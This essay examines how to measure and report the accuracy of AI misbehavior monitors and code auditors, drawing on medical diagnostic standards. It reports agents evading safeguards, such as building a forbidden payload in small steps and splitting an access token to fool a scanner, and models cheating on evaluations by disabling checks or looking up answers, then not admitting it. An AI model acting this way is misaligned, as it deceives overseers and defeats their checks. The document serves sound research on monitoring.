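The correction fails if reviewers choose sessions for reasons that nobody records, such as a hunch. Suppose users complain about 2,000 unflagged sessions, of which 200 are guilty, and reviewers check those 2,000. An analyst who mistakes them for a random sample will conclude that 10% of all unflagged sessions are guilty and that the monitor's sensitivity is 0.3%. If the log records the complaints, the analyst can count those sessions as a separate group and estimate the rest from a random sample.

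Begg and Greenes's method also treats the reviewers' judgment as correct. If reviewers wrongly judged one in a thousand innocent sessions guilty, they would on average report about three guilty sessions in a random sample of 3,000, even if the monitor had missed nothing. Those three errors could lower the estimated detection rate from 100% to 23%. A second, more careful review of the three sessions would take little time.

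Reviewers can also overlook misbehavior, perhaps more often in sessions without an alert. The monitor's alert can point them to a suspicious action, so the evidence in a flagged session is pre-localized, but in an unflagged session they have to search the whole record. If reviewers recognized all the guilty sessions with an alert but only half of those without one, the three they found without an alert would correspond to about 1,998 misses. Sensitivity would then be 13%, so even the corrected figure of 23% would be too high.

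### What flagged cases can establish

The sensitivities of two monitors can be compared without knowing how many cases each missed. If both monitors read the same sessions and people check everything that either one flags, the ratio of confirmed cases equals the ratio of sensitivities, because both had the same number of guilty sessions to find. If one has 300 confirmed cases and the other has 240, the first is 1.25 times as sensitive, but their sensitivities could be 95% and 76%, or 25% and 20%.

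A monitor can also help a company fix problems before anyone knows the monitor's miss rate. One OpenAI agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including building a forbidden payload in small steps so that no single step looked suspicious. OpenAI found that its developer prompt had encouraged this and changed the wording. IT Brief UK reports that similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

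A fall in detected incidents is good evidence of improvement if the monitor's sensitivity stays the same. If the new prompt also made the remaining incidents subtler, the monitor would catch a smaller share of them, and detected incidents would fall by a larger percentage than actual incidents.

### Two government searches for cheating

Government institutes that test AI models use similar monitors to find cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking tests in which a model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. The model cheats if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule, for example by attacking the software that runs the test. An AI monitor read each run and labeled both the run and its individual actions.

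AISI tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. If they found them without the monitor's help, verification bias doesn't affect the miss rate on those examples. But cheating that people can recognize may also be easier for a monitor to catch than other cheating. AISI found that every model it analyzed tried to cheat at least some of the time. It says that the monitor may have missed some cases and treats its results as lower bounds on how often models tried to cheat.

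A count of flagged runs is a lower bound only if there are at least as many misses as false alarms. If f is the monitor's false alarm rate, the true share of guilty runs is:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (Se − f)

Suppose a monitor flags 70% of runs with misbehavior and 2% of runs without it. If it flags 12% of all runs, about 15% contain misbehavior, so the flagged share is a lower bound. If it flags only 4%, about 3% contain misbehavior, so the flagged share is too high. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, which makes it more plausible that its flagged share is a lower bound.

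AISI could not have reliably checked the monitor's verdicts by asking the models. When AISI asked them about their conduct, they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention it in their written reasoning either. For the capability results it publishes, AISI also has people read the transcripts for cheating.

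The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used an AI tool to search its old test logs. Hamin and Edelman give the share of runs in which a model succeeded by cheating, again as lower bounds.

| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
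| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Disabled checks or wrote code just to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Human reviewers confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported, so the tool's false alarms can't have inflated these figures unless the reviewers made the same mistakes. The figures are therefore safer lower bounds than a count of unreviewed flags. CAISI warns that the tool could have missed some cases.

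Reviewing every case is much more practical for the SWE-bench search than for millions of coding sessions. The search covered five models on 498 tasks each, or 2,490 runs, and found seven successful cheats. People could read all 2,490 runs in about 415 hours at ten minutes each. They could also skip the runs that the automatic grader recorded as failures without biasing the count of successful cheats, since a failed run cannot contain one.

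CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes, so reviewers looking for attempts could not skip the failed runs. On Cybench, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle without solving it, and no guess was right.

### Staged and replayed misbehavior

The usual alternative to checking unflagged sessions is to stage the misbehavior, so that testers know it occurred whatever the monitor decides. This removes verification bias, but the staged cases may not resemble real ones. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but the company noted that the test was in several ways easier for the monitor than real use. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* found that the measured miss rate of a former OpenAI production monitor ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on the staged cases.

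Even a small random check of real traffic can show that a result on staged cases is too optimistic. Suppose the monitor in the million-session example had caught 95% of staged attacks. If it did equally well on real misbehavior, its 300 confirmed cases would imply about 316 sessions with misbehavior, of which it missed only 16. But the low end of the random check's range was 206 misses. Unless the reviewers were wrong about the three sessions they found, the staged attacks must have been easier to catch than the real misbehavior.

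Replaying real incidents makes a test less artificial. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model designed to work for long periods. In one incident, the model had split an access token into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognize it. OpenAI built a new monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, then replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity.

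OpenAI lists some of the actions that the safeguards missed, so it evidently had another way of finding them. One of these actions was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. The low severity rating may therefore partly reflect luck.

The replays could include only incidents that OpenAI already knew about, much as HoF-Bench included only flaws that AISLE's system had already found. Any kind of misbehavior that nobody had noticed would be missing from the test. The model also didn't always misbehave again in the replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction, and a replay without the misbehavior can't show whether the monitor would have caught it.

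By October 2026, OpenAI's monitoring had several stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews sessions, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and then a human response. OpenAI's evaluation methods include recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic.

Audits of current traffic could provide the missing estimate of sensitivity if they include a random sample of sessions that raised no alarm. In a system where each stage passes on only the sessions it flags, four automated stages that each keep 90% of the sessions with misbehavior they receive would together keep 66%. The audit sample would have to include sessions that the first stage discarded, because a sample drawn only from later stages would omit everything the first stage missed.

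## What a report on a detector's accuracy should state

A company choosing a detector often has only a published report to judge it by. If the report doesn't mention that the testers supplied the faulty file, or that all the innocent cases were tidy, the company can't allow for it. Doctors have the same problem with diagnostic tests. Since 2003, medical researchers have drawn up standard lists of what a study of a test should report and what its readers should check.

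### STARD and QUADAS

STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) lists what every study of a medical test's accuracy should report. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), the current version, has 30 items. Researchers should say where they found their participants and whether they enrolled them consecutively, at random or for convenience. They should report how severe the disease was in the people who had it and what other conditions the rest had. They should also say whether the people reading the test already knew the true diagnosis. The results should include a diagram of how many people entered and left the study at each stage, a table of test results against true diagnoses, and confidence intervals.

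STARD-AI, which extends STARD to diagnostic tests that use AI, appeared in 2025. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026), it adds items on the source of the data, how researchers divided them between training and testing, the model's version, the conditions under which the model ran, and how its output became a diagnosis.

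A study can report all of this and still be badly designed, so reviewers use a separate tool, QUADAS, to judge the design. Its 2011 version, QUADAS-2, covers four domains: patient selection, the test, the reference standard, and flow and timing, which concerns who dropped out and how long passed between the test and the diagnosis. In each domain, reviewers answer a few factual questions with yes, no or unclear. A "no" is a reason to look more closely but doesn't automatically disqualify the study.

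QUADAS also separates bias from applicability. *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that an unbiased study of a rapid antigen test in children may not answer a question about adults. Similarly, an unbiased test on isolated functions may not answer a question about whole projects.

QUADAS-3 replaced QUADAS-2 in February 2026, and the University of Bristol, which hosts the tool, recommends the new version. Its domains are participants, index test (the test under study), target condition and analysis. Reviewers judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one judgment for the whole study, which suits a detector that has one score on functions and another on projects. They first describe an ideal trial, then look for departures from it. For a monitor, the ideal might be a large random sample of sessions from the company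 that will use it, with experts who determine whether misbehavior occurred in each session without seeing the monitor's output. Hardly anyone could afford that, but a list of the departures would show readers where errors could have entered.

Researchers who test AI monitors and auditors have not widely adopted any reporting standard. The medical tools only partly meet this need. The developers of QUADAS-AI announced it in 2021, but Kachmar and colleagues had found no finished version by September 30, 2026. They also say that their own framework has no dedicated solution for models with undisclosed training data or for hosted models that change over time. Outside medicine, Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators of AI agents check transcripts for cheating and agree on what agents may use in each benchmark. Their advice is about testing an agent's abilities and doesn't cover how to report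 a detector's accuracy.

### Whether the lists improved published studies

Reporting in medicine has improved, but only slightly. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations that found papers reported, on average, 1.4 more of the 25 items on the first STARD list after it was published. They concede that a list alone is not enough to improve reporting substantially.

Requiring authors to use the list helped somewhat. The journal *Radiology* made such checklists mandatory in 2016, and Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023) compared its diagnostic studies from 2015 and 2019 in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*. The median number of items reported rose from 18.0 to 19.5 out of 29. The share of studies with a flow diagram rose from 38% to 96%, but only 3 of the 27 studies from 2019 printed the table of test results against true diagnoses, which readers can use to recalculate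 everything else.

*European Radiology* only encouraged its authors to follow STARD. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022) found that the journal's average rose from 15.1 items to 16.3. Neither comparison included a journal with an unchanged policy, so part of both gains may reflect a general trend. *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* found that reporting improved after STARD for two kinds of heart scan and stayed the same for the third.

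Randomized trials of gentler measures have been disappointing. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, had journals email some peer reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often leave out. Papers on clinical trials then reported 69.3% of the items, compared with 66.6% without the email, and trial protocols reported 46.1%, compared with 45.6%. Both differences could easily be chance. These were studies of treatments, but there is no obvious reason reminders would work better for diagnostic tests. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, gave authors writing templates with such items built in and found no reliable evidence that this improved reporting.

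Reporting is similarly uneven in medical studies of newer AI systems. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (2026) found that almost all trials stated what the AI was for, about a third reported an error analysis, and none described how they handled poor-quality input data.

All these studies counted what papers reported, so they don't show that the underlying tests became less biased. For AI detectors, a conference or a customer would probably achieve most by requiring a few specific tables and rejecting reports without them, because even with a mandatory checklist, most papers in *Radiology* omitted the most useful table.

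### The four domains as questions about a detector

The QUADAS-2 domains translate fairly directly.

| QUADAS-2 domain | Questions for a test of an AI misbehavior detector |
|---|---|
| Patient selection | How did the testers choose the guilty and innocent cases? Which kinds of case did they leave out? |
| The test | What did they tell the detector about the location or type of fault? Did they settle the prompt and threshold before seeing the results? |
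| Reference standard | Who decided which cases were guilty, and on what evidence? Did they know the detector's verdict? |
| Flow and timing | Which cases did the testers drop or never check? Did the detector or its underlying model change during the test? |

An unrealistic share of guilty cases does not by itself bias a test. Reitsma and colleagues explain that researchers can sample ill and healthy people separately without distorting sensitivity or specificity, as long as they draw both samples at random from one consecutive series of suspected patients. Distortion arises when the two groups come from different sources, as in one benchmark whose attack and innocent transcripts used different labels for the same shell command.

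The report should state every hint the detector received and where a user would get the same hint. Neither STARD nor QUADAS-2 has an item on telling the detector where a fault is, but doing so breaks an existing rule. QUADAS-2 includes a question on whether the people reading a test did so without knowing the result of the reference standard. Testers who plant a fault in one file and then hand the auditor that file reveal part of that result. The exception is information that the person reading the test would have anyway. Reitsma and colleagues say that radiologists reading a CT scan may see an earlier ultrasound result if they would also see it in practice. Likewise, a list of suspicious files is fair only if the auditing system produced it itself.

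Choosing a threshold after seeing the results also inflates accuracy, because the threshold that works best on one set of cases does so partly by chance. The effect is smaller with at least 100 guilty and 100 innocent cases. Picking the best of ten prompts on the test cases probably inflates accuracy in the same way.

Mistakes in the reference standard can raise or lower a monitor's measured accuracy. If the test cases are labeled by the same AI model the monitor is built on, the two may well make the same mistakes, and the monitor will look more accurate than it is. If the labeler's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, they are counted as the monitor's errors and make it look less accurate. The worst arrangement is to count the monitor's own flag as evidence of misbehavior.

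Cases without a clear verdict are easy to leave out of the results. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of CT scans of the heart's arteries, some of which were unreadable. Counting the unreadable scans as errors gave an AUROC of 0.93, while other methods, including leaving them out, gave 0.96 to 0.99. AI detectors produce such cases when they run out of time or money, or when they refuse to answer, as one Claude model did with most transcripts of divided payments.

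### One code auditor, reported badly and well

Suppose a company plants one act of sabotage in each of 100 software projects and tests its code auditor on them. It reports only that the auditor detected 100% of the sabotage, with a false alarm rate of 2%.

Both figures are correct, but readers can't tell from the report that the auditor saw only the function containing the sabotage, or that the innocent cases were random functions from projects nobody had tampered with.

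A better report on the same auditor would give the model's version, the dates of the test, the full prompt, the spending limit for each audit and the number of runs per case. It would state who wrote the sabotage and how they chose what to sabotage. It would give results for the same 100 projects at three levels: the whole project, the right file and the right function.

It would also include two sets of innocent cases: the same 100 projects, repaired by removing only the sabotage, and 100 clean projects drawn at random from the code the auditor will check in use. For the tests on a file or function, the testers supply the repaired file or function from each repaired project and a random one from each clean project.

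There are 100 cases in each group, so the figures below are both counts and percentages. The 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses.

| Material supplied | Sabotaged: flagged | Sabotaged: right fault named | Repaired: flagged | Clean: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 100 (96–100) | 96 (90–98) | 55 (45–64) | 2 (1–7) |
| File | 82 (73–88) | 70 (60–78) | 40 (31–50) | 9 (5–16) |
| Whole project | 62 (52–71) | 41 (32–51) | 35 (26–45) | 24 (17–33) |

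The two figures in the one-sentence report came from the top row. In use, the auditor will get whole projects, so the bottom row applies. If 100 of the company's next 10,000 projects contain sabotage, a company relying on the short report would expect 100 true alarms and about 200 false ones. At the bottom row's rates, it would get 62 true alarms, 41 of them naming the right fault, and nearly 2,400 false ones.

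The auditor failed to name the real fault in 59 whole sabotaged projects, but it still flagged 21 of them (36%) for the wrong reason. It flagged repaired projects at nearly the same rate, 35%, so the sabotage probably had little to do with those 21 alarms.

Testing the same projects at every level shows where the company should spend its effort. The auditor named 96 faults in isolated functions and 41 in whole projects. If the 41 were all among the 96, then there are 55 faults that the auditor can recognize but, in a whole project, either doesn't find or finds and doesn't report. It missed only four when given the right function. Better search could therefore help a lot, though perhaps not with all 55, since some may be harder to recognize with the rest of the project in view.

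The report should also account for unfinished audits. Suppose the auditor reached its spending limit on eight of the sabotaged projects. The table counts these as unflagged because the company would let a project through if its audit didn't finish. Excluding them from the calculation would raise sensitivity on whole projects from 62% to 67%. If the company would send unfinished audits to a person, each should count as a flag, whether or not the project was sabotaged.

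#### What a perfect score leaves open

Catching 100 out of 100 does not prove that an auditor never misses. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector's true miss rate is p, the chance that it misses nothing in n cases falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. After 100 cases without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. The interval in the table runs down to 96% rather than 97% because it allows for error in both directions. The rule works for false alarms too.

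A report should state how many separate projects, faults and models its runs came from, because the cases have to be independent. If the company had run the auditor ten times on each of ten projects, it would have 100 results, but runs on the same project would tend to agree. If they always agreed, there would really be only ten cases, and the miss rate could be as high as 26%.

A confidence interval also reflects only random error. The sensitivity of 62% on whole projects lies far outside the interval of 96% to 100% for functions. Testing a thousand more functions would narrow that interval but not bring it closer to 62%. Reitsma and colleagues likewise note that confidence intervals in medical studies provide no information about systematic error.

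### Objections to borrowing medical standards

A hospital can usually find patients with the disease it wants to test for, while a company may have only a handful of confirmed cases of serious misbehavior by its AI agents. A detector that catches all five of five real incidents could still have a miss rate of 45%. Testers can get around this by measuring the two error rates on different material. Innocent sessions are plentiful, so testers can measure false alarms on real traffic, after checking a sample of it for misbehavior, and use planted cases to measure sensitivity. The report should then give the two figures separately rather than combine them into an AUROC, which could be high merely because planted sessions look different from real ones. This makes the false alarm rate trustworthy, but the sensitivity figure still depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real misbehavior.

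Another difference is that an AI system, unlike a tumor, might change its behavior in response to a detector, especially if its developer uses the detector's verdicts in training. A sensitivity figure would then go out of date in a way that most medical figures don't. STARD-AI's requirement to name the model's version helps a little, and a report on a detector should also name the version of the monitored system. Testers can also let the people who design the attacks study the detector first, and report each kind of attack separately, because an average would hide the worst result. Results for OpenAI's former production monitor show how wide the spread can be. But testers can include only attacks that they or their models can think of. A more capable system might find others, which would make the published worst case too optimistic.

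Detailed reports could also spoil the test, because models can find published cases online, as some did with hacking puzzles, or learn them in training. To limit this risk, a report can describe how the testers made their cases, print the counts and show a few examples while keeping the rest private. STARD similarly doesn't require researchers to publish their patients' records. An outside group could run new detectors on the private cases, and the testers could release old cases once they have replacements.

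Keeping test cases private prevents outsiders from checking them, and outsiders have found some of the worst faults in published tests. A reader could try the repaired FreeBSD function on one of AISLE's models only because the code was public. Xu and Gao likewise needed access to the failed runs to notice where the agent's written reasoning stopped. When cases are private, readers have to trust that the testers, or an auditor the testers chose, looked for such clues.

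Realistic tests cost more. If an audit costs 10 cents for a function and $50 for a whole project, the test in the top row of the table costs $30 and the one in the bottom row costs $15,000. Testing on functions first can still rule out bad detectors cheaply, as case-control studies do in medicine, unless the functions leave out evidence the detectors need. A small sample of whole projects is enough to reveal a large gap. If the auditor named the right fault in 12 of 30 sabotaged projects, the confidence interval would be 25% to 58%, still far below its 96% on functions. But a small sample can't show that false alarms are rare. An auditor that raised none on 30 clean projects could still have a false alarm rate of nearly 10%, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms in 10,000 clean projects.
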